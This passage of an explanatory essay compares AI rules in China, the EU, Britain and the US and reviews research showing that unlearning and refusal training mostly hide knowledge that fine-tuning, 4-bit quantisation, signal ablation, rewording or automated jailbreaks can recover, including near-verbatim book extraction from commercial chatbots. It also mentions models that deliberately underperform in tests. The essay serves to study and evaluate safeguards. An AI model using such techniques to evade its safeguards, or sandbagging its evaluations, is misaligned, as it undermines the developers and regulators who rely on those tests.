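Most of the copyright, privacy and defamation law covered so far is older than chatbots, but lawmakers writing rules specifically for AI can choose what to test. Some of these rules test a model's answers, some its training data, and some only whether the developer followed its own safety plan. Very few test what somebody could recover from the weights.

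### China tests raw answers and training data

China has the most precise tests. A national standards committee published safety requirements for generative AI (TC260-003) in February 2024. A national standard based on them, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025, and its full text is in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The standard is formally a recommendation, but officials can use it when they register and evaluate public chatbots. Companies including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft it.

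The standard lists 31 risks, which range from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to age discrimination, copyright infringement and defamation. The false record about Verrin would therefore count. The developer builds banks of test questions, and the checks then work as follows:

| What is checked | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
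| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

The 90% mark applies to what the model itself produces, before any other software processes it. A developer can therefore meet it by suppressing behaviour inside the model, but not by filtering the model's output. Suppose 80% of a model's raw answers are acceptable and an output filter catches nine out of every ten bad ones. Users would see bad answers only 2% of the time, but the model would fail. If the developer instead used refusal training to raise the raw figure to 95%, the model would pass, even if its weights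 still contained everything it had learned to refuse.

Blocking whole subjects would not work either. The questions the model should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, among other topics, which are close to the subjects of many questions it should refuse. A developer that removed everything about Chinese politics from the training data would probably do badly on the questions the model should answer. The easiest way to pass is to suppress certain answers, by teaching the model about these subjects and then training it to decline some questions about them.

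Developers also write the test questions. They must update the question banks at least monthly, but the standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. A developer that trained and tested a model on the same questions could score well without changing its other answers much, as carmakers did well on a driving cycle they knew in advance.

The limits on training data go further than any test of outputs. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, the developer must check a sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It must check again after collection, then filter all the data before training. Refusal training can't help a developer pass these checks. They should keep a good deal of material from reaching the model's weights, though they aren't strictly model-level rules because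 nobody examines the weights.

The data rules can reduce how much pornography or incitement a model learns from, but they can't do much about the few records behind one man's complaint. If a developer trains on a billion documents and software finds that 98% are acceptable, 20 million bad ones can remain. If three of the billion are the pages about Verrin, the chance that a hand-checked sample of 4,000 includes any of them is about one in 83,000. The software check covers more pages, but it would have to detect that the conviction was false.

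The standard also mentions machine unlearning, but as a way to deal with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. It is unclear how closely companies follow such standards. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translates Chinese AI documents, doubts that they will always do so while rushing to release new models.

### Sexual images: published pictures, safeguards and tools

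Laws on sexual images regulate the same technology in very different ways. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. This removal rule is an output-level rule that applies later than most, because it takes effect only after somebody has published the output. The developer of the model that made the image has no duty under the removal rule unless it also runs such a platform.

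A takedown rule applies only after an image has been posted. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found live manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women. But 22 members appeared on what the researchers call gateway sites, which put a politician's portrait or biography next to a link to an AI tool that can digitally undress her. A platform could meet the 48-hour takedown deadline every time without changing those pages or the tools.

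The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. This law is separate from the proposed GDPR changes in the same package. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council and the Parliament added the ban to the Commission's original proposal. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

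Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the test, which for providers comes down to three questions:

1. Is generating such material the system's intended purpose? If so, the ban applies, whatever safeguards the system has.
2. If not, do its design, training or capabilities make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification? If they don't, the ban does not apply.
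3. If they do, does the system have reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the material and correct misuse? If it does, the ban does not apply.

To comply, the provider of a general image generator can therefore either train a model that can't readily make these images, and stop at the second question, or leave the ability in place and rely on safeguards at the third. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of such safeguards, both of which suppress the ability rather than remove it. The small cost model suggests that most companies will choose the safeguards, however large the fine.

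Open-weight models are harder to classify. Early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion had a safety filter that users could disable by editing a line or two of code. That edit seems too small to count as a significant technical modification, so the publisher of such a system would probably have to rely on safeguards that anyone can switch off. Fine-tuning a model on a few hundred pictures is a closer case. If regulators decide that it is not significant either, publishers will have to consider what people can recover from the weights, and the ban will work as a model-level rule for them. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover misuse of open-weight models. The European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

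Ordinary criminal law on child abuse images is stricter than these laws because possession is itself an offence. In both Britain and the United States, a developer that knowingly keeps such images in its training data commits a crime even if its model never produces one. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that LAION-5B, a list of links to billions of online images that developers used for training, included links to more than 1,000 known abuse images. The organisation behind the list withdrew it and published a cleaned version the following year. The law left no real alternative to removing the links, but removing them did not change the models that developers had already trained on the old list.

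Such a model might itself count as illegal material. British and American definitions of an image both include stored data that is "capable of conversion" into one. Those words might well cover weights that had memorised a photograph, and a criminal court would then face the question from the Munich copyright cases. The words fit less easily when a model was never trained on abuse images but can produce them by combining what it learned from ordinary photographs of children and from adult pornography.

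The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in Britain in 2025, deals with some of those models directly. The bill criminalises making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering a "CSA image-generator", meaning anything made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The definition includes programs and other electronic information, so it can cover a file of weights on someone's laptop. An output filter would be no defence for a person who had fine-tuned a model for this purpose. But the test is still what somebody made or adapted the tool to do, not what the weights contain, so a general-purpose model with the same hidden ability falls outside the definition.

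Making an abuse image is a crime whatever the reason, so a British developer risked breaking the law by testing whether its model could produce one. In November 2025 the government proposed an exception for authorised testers. Without an exception, a developer can install a filter but can't lawfully check what the model would do if the filter failed.

### Safeguards that have to survive tampering

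The copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI concerned infringing outputs, but the code goes further on safety. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to the most advanced models, and the experts who led its drafting assumed it would cover 5 to 15 companies. It lists four risks that every signatory has to assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, large cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation of people. Nothing in that list would help Verrin, but the chapter is probably the most demanding text in force for a developer whose model contains knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous.

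Signatories agree that their safeguards will be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how they release the model. Jailbreaking means using prompts that trick a model into ignoring its training. The code's examples of safeguards include both removal, by filtering training data, and suppression, by output filters or refusal training. Signatories can choose between them, but they have to test the result in ways that an ordinary output-level rule doesn't require:

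- The testers have to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could, for instance by fine-tuning it.
- They get access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as one that never refuses. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests.
- The developer has to report the difference between the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when the model's abilities are fully drawn out.

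The last of these is close to a legal duty to report recoverability. If a model looks harmless with its refusal training but dangerous after a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, the developer's report to the EU's AI Office should show the gap. Testers also have to guard against models that deliberately underperform in tests.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) generally counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the "model" when signatories assess a risk, so a company can't assess only the well-behaved version it offers the public. Signatories also accept that the commitments should be read in light of their purpose, which directly addresses McBarnet's concern about companies that follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose.

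How much this favours removal depends on what the developer does with the weights. Suppose two companies have trained equally capable models that contain dangerous virology knowledge. The first offers its model only through its own website, where it can filter answers, watch for suspicious users and keep the weights secure. If these measures hold up in testing, it can probably comply without removing anything. The second wants to publish its weights, so it can't rely on a filter and would find it much harder to show that its safeguards were robust. That gives it a strong reason to remove the virology from its training data or not publish the weights.

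For the first company, securing the weights substitutes for removal. The code requires security good enough to stop, among others, a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. But it lifts the whole security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one model that people can already download. This is sensible because thieves gain little by stealing a model worse than one they can get free. But a downloadable model might be better in general and know less virology, because its developer filtered the training data. If the AI Office read "less capable" as referring to general ability, a company could stop guarding the more dangerous model.

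The code is also less strict than these tests suggest, because signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk. They have to justify the criteria and leave a safety margin for safeguards that people might get round, but the code sets no fixed number of fine-tuning steps as a pass mark. It mainly regulates the company's process, which includes some tests of the model. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, among others, and xAI for the safety chapter alone. Other companies still have to meet the AI Act's requirements, which the Commission has had the power to enforce since August 2026, but they can show compliance in other ways.

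### American safety laws check the plan

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is more purely a process rule. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million.

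SB 53 sets no standard for how robust a safeguard must be, and it doesn't reward developers for removing a capability rather than suppressing it. A developer whose framework relies entirely on output filters complies if it describes them, uses them and reports what goes wrong. This invites what Krawiec called cosmetic compliance, though two features of the law limit it. The public can read the framework, so outside experts can point out that it is weak. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that claimed to have removed virology knowledge from a model when it had only trained the model to refuse would be taking a serious legal risk.

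New York's RAISE Act, like California's SB 53, mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, much less than in California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a template for such frameworks that marks which parts come from the EU code and which from SB 53. A company that serves both markets may well write one document for both, and the EU's tougher testing rules could then influence what it does in California.

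Congress could change this. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of them law, that would set up federal evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers of advanced models get approval before release, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Their effect on suppression would depend on what the evaluators tested. A developer could win approval with a good filter if evaluators tried only the finished product, but approval would work much more like a model-level rule if they could fine-tune the model or switch off its safeguards.

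### Hiring audits compare results

Discrimination law has measured outcomes for decades, since an employer's motives are hard to prove. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies this to software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of them:

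impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group.

In an invented example, a tool selects 200 of 400 men (50%) and 105 of 300 women (35%). The impact ratio for women is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70. Under a federal rule of thumb from 1978, a ratio below 0.80 is generally a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 requires only an audit of the tool's outputs and publication of the results. It sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish the 0.70 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although rejected applicants could use the figure as evidence in a lawsuit under other laws.

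A company that wanted a better ratio could leave the model alone and add points to every woman's score until the ratio reached 1. This would be a clear case of suppression, but since 1991 US federal law has barred employers from adjusting employment test scores on the basis of race, sex, religion or national origin. Congress wanted to stop employers from grading applicants on separate curves and wasn't considering AI. The result is still unusual, because a company can't lawfully correct the output in the most direct way and has to look at what the tool measures. It might find, for example, that the model penalises gaps in employment, and retrain it without that information.

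Developers can still suppress bias in less direct ways. If the tool is a language model, they could instruct it to ignore names and pronouns, or train it to give balanced answers. Studies of hidden bias have found that a model can pass direct tests while keeping stereotypes that affect its decisions. An applicant who gets a fair result has little reason to care what the weights contain, but an audit covers only the applicants in its data. In some circumstances the law lets an employer rely on other employers' records, and a ratio of 0.95 for warehouse jobs doesn't show that the tool will treat applicants for nursing jobs fairly.

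The EU's AI Act also regulates the development process. Developers of high-risk systems, including hiring tools, must examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Companies don't have to comply yet because the Digital Omnibus postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes.

### Would suppression alone be enough?

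The answers below assume that the suppression works as intended in normal use.

| Rule | What it tests | Type | Would suppression alone pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, GB/T 45654-2025: answers | The model's raw answers and refusals | Output-level | Yes with refusal training; no with only an output filter |
| China, GB/T 45654-2025: data | Samples of the training data | Closest to process, with pass marks | No |
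| US Take It Down Act | Published images and how quickly platforms remove them | Output-level | Yes; it sets no standard for models |
| EU ban on sexual images | Intended purpose, or foreseeable outputs without adequate safeguards | Mostly output-level | Yes, unless such images are the system's purpose |
| Possession of child abuse images | What someone holds, including training data | Data, possibly weights | No |
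| UK offence for image generators | What someone made or adapted the tool to do | Purpose of the tool | No |
| EU safety code, private weights | The developer's risk assessment, including fine-tuning tests | Process with model-level tests | Probably, if the safeguards hold and the weights are secure |
| EU safety code, published weights | The same | Process with model-level tests | Probably not, if the hidden ability is dangerous |
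| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Whether the developer publishes and follows a safety framework | Process | Yes, if the developer is honest about it |
| Bills before Congress | Government evaluations | Undecided | Depends on what evaluators can test |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Whether an auditor has compared selection rates | Process, measuring outputs | Yes; there is no pass mark |

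## Can suppressed knowledge and behaviour be recovered?

Suppression alone would satisfy many of these rules as long as it kept working. Researchers have tried for several years to undo it by fine-tuning models, compressing them, interfering with their internal signals or rephrasing the question, and they have usually succeeded. It is less clear what these successes prove, because a model that gives a forbidden answer after tampering may have kept the answer all along or may have learned it during the tampering.

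### Retrieving and relearning

Suppose the developer has trained its chatbot to forget the false record about Verrin, and a sceptic fine-tunes it on 200 news reports about fraud trials. The chatbot then states that Verrin was convicted of fraud. If one of the 200 reports repeated the false claim, the sceptic has taught it to the model again, and could have done the same to a model whose training data never mentioned Verrin. If none of them mentioned him, the claim was probably still in the chatbot's weights. Even then, the sceptic should ask it about a few strangers, because training on 200 reports of fraud trials might make it say that anyone was convicted of fraud.

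Researchers have two main controls for telling whether a model is retrieving forgotten knowledge or relearning it. One is to fine-tune the model on some of the forgotten facts and test it only on the others. The other is to compare it with a model that never saw the data. Some experiments avoid this ambiguity because they leave the weights unchanged or change them too crudely to add any answers.

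Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed their test around held-out facts. They began by defining removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The unlearning has removed the answer if

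I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing tells you about another. In words, if the true answer had been 1949 instead of 1948, the unlearned weights would have looked no different, apart from the chance variation in any training run.

Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it. They used Llama 3, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, and questions it could already answer, such as the years of major events in the 20th century. They applied an unlearning method to all the facts, fine-tuned the model on 628 of the questions and tested it on another 157. The year of one event reveals almost nothing about the year of another, so a large improvement on the 157 test questions had to come from information still in the weights. They then divided the unlearned model's accuracy on those questions by the original model's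 accuracy after the same fine-tuning.

For knowledge from the model's original training, this ratio was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested, so most of the knowledge had survived. The ratio slightly overstates the recovery, because a model can get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. If the original model scored 80%, for example, 88% of that would be about 70%. The unlearned model would then have regained about 45 of the 55 percentage points between guessing and the original score, or a little over 80%.

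Deeb and Roger also ran the second control, but only on invented facts. They fine-tuned a model on the random birth years of made-up people. A model that had never been taught these birthdays scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones, not far above guessing. Two of the three unlearning methods did surprisingly well. Their recovery ratio was below 35%, so their accuracy can't have been above 35% either, which is close to the untaught model's score. These methods may have removed most of the facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added late by fine-tuning are more superficial and therefore easier to erase. If so, benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then remove them make unlearning look better than it is. The record about Verrin entered the model during its original training, which seems to be the harder case.

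The test can fail in one direction, by missing facts that the model still holds. If an unlearning method hid every fact in a different part of the model, fine-tuning on some facts might not release the others. But the test did find facts that the researchers had hidden on purpose. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers (the successive stages of its processing), then unlearned them by changing only the second half, so the first half must still have held them. Accuracy fell to 35% after unlearning and quickly returned to 83% after fine-tuning.

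### How little it takes

Deeb and Roger's paper was one of several in 2024 that reached similar conclusions using different methods. That June, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) had shown in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that harmless text could "jog" a model's memory. In one experiment, they made a model memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel and unlearn it, then fine-tuned it on general facts about the characters. The facts contained no text from the excerpt, but the model's completions of its passages again became much closer to the original.

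A toy experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests why. They trained a model on lists of English first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark", then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. They then fine-tuned it on text that always stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". The model went back to producing "Anthony Mark" in every test if the pair had appeared seven times in the original data, but never if it had appeared only once. The unlearning had made "Anthony" less likely but had left much of the link from "Anthony" to "Mark" in place. Something similar could happen to Verrin if a customer fine-tuned the chatbot on accurate pages about his business.

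Their results on dangerous biology are harder to interpret. A second language model rated the answers from 1 to 10, and the average rose from 1.27 after unlearning to 6.2 after fine-tuning on general material from public articles, which the researchers had chosen to exclude direct answers. But unlearning had left the model writing near-gibberish, and relevant, well-written answers earned higher ratings, so part of the rise may only show that the model could form sentences again.

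Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, because a model doesn't need to write well to pick an option. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with refusal training. It used the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, a benchmark meant to measure hazardous knowledge. RMU scrambles a model's internal signals when the topic comes up, and NPO is a gentler variant of gradient ascent. The original model answered 64.4% of the questions correctly.

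| Treatment | Accuracy after treatment | Accuracy after fine-tuning on 10 examples from other material | Share of the loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

The ten examples came from material that the model was supposed to keep, and ten passages could hardly contain the answers to hundreds of questions. This is good evidence that the model was retrieving knowledge it still had, even without a comparison to a model that never learned the biology. The researchers also restored the RMU model without changing its weights. At each layer, they found a direction in the internal signals that the unlearning seemed to depend on, and cancelled it as the model ran. Accuracy returned to 64.7%, and cancelling a few signals could not have taught the model biology.

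RMU was supposed to change the model more deeply than refusal training, but on this test it was easier to reverse. It hid the knowledge better from one technique that tries to read answers off the model's intermediate layers. Łucki and colleagues concluded that current unlearning methods mostly obscure hazardous knowledge, much as refusal training does.

Suppressed knowledge can sometimes be recovered without access to the model's internals. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that rewording a question or putting five worked examples before it could raise accuracy on unlearning benchmarks more than tenfold. This also matters for rules on model outputs, because ordinary users often reword questions.

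### Tampering as a routine test

Most early studies tried a few unlearning methods each. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods against 11 attacks. It used 65 models, saved at various stages. Five attacks searched for prompts to bring out the hidden biology knowledge. The other six tampered with the model by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights or disturbing its internal signals.

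The method with the best overall score, representation rerouting, cut accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 70% to 26%. The most successful prompt attack raised it to only 28%, but the most successful tampering attack raised it to 66%. A regulator who tested this model only by typing in questions would have thought that almost none of the knowledge remained. The gap between the two attacks is similar to the one assumed in the small cost model.

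All the fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. A single step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. However, some of these runs trained on biology papers, including papers from the collection that the unlearning had targeted, and there was no comparison with a model that had never studied the subject. The experiment therefore doesn't fully rule out relearning, though it is hard to believe that one adjustment of the weights taught a model that much biology.

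TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, held up much better, with accuracy of only 36% after the strongest attack. But in this experiment it also reduced the model's score on a conversation test from 7.8 to 1.2 out of 10, too low for a developer to sell the model as a chatbot.

Che and colleagues also found that fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran attacks that most of the team had no access to, fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. An evaluator can't try every prompt that a future user might think of, but fine-tuning usually gives a cautious estimate of what such prompts could bring out.

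Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one is much easier when the model is small. In *SoK: Unlearnability and Unlearning for Model Dememorization*, Mengying Zhang, Derui Wang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with a ten-class image classifier. They used several methods to make it forget one class, then tried to recover that class through limited changes to the weights. After these attempts, the unlearned models behaved quite differently from the retrained model for every method except one based on fine-tuning, even where the method had looked successful beforehand. This meets the second standard, but the case is unusual because the researchers had altered the pictures in the class to be forgotten to make them hard to learn from.

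### Recovery by rounding

A developer can even undo its own unlearning by accident. Companies often compress a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware, storing each weight less precisely. This is called quantisation. In its simplest form, it replaces a weight w with

Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1).

Here N is the number of bits used for each weight, and max|w| is the largest weight in the group, ignoring signs. Δ is the distance between neighbouring values that remain available.

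Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8 and the developer compresses the group to 4 bits. Then the rounding step Δ is 0.8/8, or 0.1, and every weight becomes a multiple of 0.1. If unlearning moved one weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3, and the change disappears. With 8 bits, Δ is 0.00625 and the two values remain distinct.

Unlearning tends to change weights only slightly, because larger changes damage the rest of the model. On the usual benchmarks, it adjusts weights in steps at least about 30 times smaller than those in Llama 3's original training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, therefore suspected that compression would return an unlearned model close to its original state. They tested this on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. When the unlearning methods also tried to protect general abilities,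 models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget before compression, and 83% after compression to 4 bits. With one method, the figure for the novels rose from 13% to 89%.

Rounding off a model's numbers doesn't teach it anything about Harry Potter, so the compressed model is retrieving what the full model still stored. A company could therefore test its full model, find no prohibited output, and then offer customers a compressed version that prints what the full one had stopped printing. That would break even a rule that covers only outputs.

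Whether compression restores unlearned text depends on the unlearning method. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, published in June 2026, presents a technique that kept memorisation low after 4-bit compression on the same two kinds of text. It also reports that, among older techniques, SimNPO's score on one measure of memorisation rose from 0 to 71 out of 100 after compression, while RMU's scores on all four measures fell slightly. Yet in Łucki's experiment, which used a different model and task, fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples almost completely reversed RMU. Showing that unlearning survives compression is therefore little evidence that it survives fine-tuning.

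### Whole books from commercial chatbots

Those experiments mostly used models small enough to run on a university's computers, while the companies in the copyright lawsuits sell much larger ones with several layers of safeguards. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave the model a sentence or so from the start of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. If it refused, they used an automated jailbreak that altered the request until it complied.

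They counted only nearly verbatim passages of at least 100 words, appearing in the right order. These are the results for the first Harry Potter novel:

| Model | Share of the book extracted | Longest passage | Jailbreak needed? | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | No | $8.16 |
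| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | Yes | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank the models by how much they leak. Harry Potter was an extreme case. Most attempts on other books recovered less than 10% of the text, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced nearly all of *1984*. Even GPT-4.1's 4% came to about 3,200 words. That model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, so it may have memorised more than it produced. All four models date from 2025, and their successors may have stronger safeguards.

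No training took place, so the models can't have relearned the books, and 9,000 words of Harry Potter is too much text to match by chance. As a check, Ahmed and colleagues tried the same procedure on a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models. It failed every time. This check serves the same purpose as testing a model that wasn't trained on the book, but the researchers changed the book instead of the model.

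Lemley and Cooper's functional test depends on how easily a work can be extracted from a model. Under that test, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably count as containing a copy of the novel, because it produced three quarters of the text on request for a few dollars at most. GPT-4.1 might not count, even if it had memorised just as much, because it needed more than 5,000 jailbreak attempts and then stopped after a chapter.

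Fine-tuning can get round such safeguards. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full prose, as a company might do to build a writing assistant. They then gave the models summaries of other books and compared the output with the originals. They tested 81 books by 47 authors, generating 100 versions of each excerpt.

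Training on Haruki Murakami's novels alone brought out long verbatim passages by more than 30 unrelated authors, some over 460 words long. GPT-4o can't have learned the text of *Coraline* from Murakami's novels, so this meets the held-out standard about as well as any experiment could. The summaries contained some phrases from the originals, but the researchers removed those matches, and books with more revealing summaries did not yield noticeably longer passages.

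Liu and colleagues also tried other training texts, using *The Handmaid's Tale* as the test. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and almost certainly in the models' original training data, worked about as well as training on Murakami's. Training on machine-written stories produced almost no long passages from the book, so learning the task was not enough. The researchers think that training on familiar literary text restores the model's access to other text it stored at the same time.

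The researchers' headline figure, that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, is the share of a book's words that fall within a matching run of at least five words in any of the generated versions. Some matches this short occur by chance. When the researchers compared the fine-tuned models' output with unrelated books, the average score was still 11%, against about 49% for the books by authors the models had not been fine-tuned on. Only about 6% of the matched words in the books by those authors were in runs of 50 words or more. The models therefore reproduced the average book mostly in fragments, but reproduced a few books almost whole. For *Coraline*, runs of more than 50 words covered 69% of the text.

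The clearest evidence of suppression comes from Llama 3.1, because Meta published the weights of its largest version before and after training it as an assistant. Before that training, the model scored up to 92% on the books tested. Afterwards it scored between 10.5% and 24.5%, and the lower end of that range is no better than chance. Fine-tuning the assistant on Murakami raised its scores to between 49.7% and 80.3%, so Meta's training had hidden most of the text and removed little of it.

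The paper, co-written by the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, bases its legal argument on the fair use rulings. In the Google Books case, the judges accepted Google's scans partly because Google kept them secure, and they acknowledged that poorly secured copies could count against fair use. Alsup likened Anthropic's filters to Google's safeguards. If a customer can undo a developer's safeguards with an ordinary fine-tuning service, authors may be able to argue that the developer's copies are poorly secured. The developer could answer that the customer broke the safeguards. No American court has yet had to choose between these arguments, but they give developers a reason to care whether suppressed material can be recovered, even if courts never examine a model's weights.

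### Prejudice that direct questions miss

Suppressed behaviour often leaves no missing answer to recover. If a developer trains a model to stop expressing racial stereotypes, the question is whether the stereotypes still affect what the model does when nobody mentions race. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave several language models short texts in African American English and standard American English, then asked what the speakers were like. The models associated African American English with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, they convicted about 69% of speakers of African American English and 62% of speakers of standard American English.

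The study also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further on people's ratings of its answers. The later model made much more favourable statements about Black people when asked directly, but its prejudice against the dialect was about the same. The two models may have differed in other ways too. The training may have missed this prejudice rather than suppressed it, because raters looking for openly racist answers may never have given feedback on dialect. Either way, the model's answers to direct questions were a misleading guide to how it would treat people.

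Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025). They adapted a psychological test in which people pair words with social groups, and gave it to eight models that their developers had trained to avoid bias. The models showed stereotyped associations across race, gender, religion and health. They also showed bias when choosing between two people. GPT-4, for instance, was more likely to recommend candidates with white-sounding names for supervisory jobs and candidates with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical ones. Forcing a model to choose between two names probably produces more bias than asking it to assess one person at a time. The study also had no versions of the models from before their safety training, so it doesn't show that this training had hidden the bias.

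Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) tested hiring more directly in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They found that instructions not to discriminate, which had seemed to remove bias in earlier studies, no longer did so when the prompt included details a real employer might add, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between otherwise similar applicants, in both commercial and open-weight models.

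But these gaps consistently favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. That is the opposite of the prejudice in the other two studies, so it can't simply be the old stereotypes coming back. Some of the bias may result from the developers' own attempts to correct those stereotypes. The instruction had worked in a simple test but failed in a more realistic one.

For an employer in New York, a gap of that size could matter whichever group it favoured. If a tool recommended interviews for 50% of women and 38% of men, the impact ratio for men would be 0.76, below the federal rule of thumb of 0.80. An audit based on real applicants might catch this, but a vendor's demonstration with short, tidy prompts probably wouldn't. Karvonen and Marks got better results by cancelling the model's internal signals for race and gender, which kept the gaps below 2.5 percentage points in every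 setting they tried. This is also suppression, since the model can still link names and colleges to groups, but it still worked when the prompts changed.

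## Can anything be removed for good, and at what cost?

Knowledge came back so easily in most of those experiments because it had never left the weights. A developer can avoid this by keeping the knowledge out of the model from the start, or by arranging the training so that it collects in weights the developer can delete later. Another method, distillation, trains a fresh model to copy only the acceptable behaviour of an old one. All of these work at least partly, but none can stop a person who has the missing material from teaching it to the model again.

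### Training without the material

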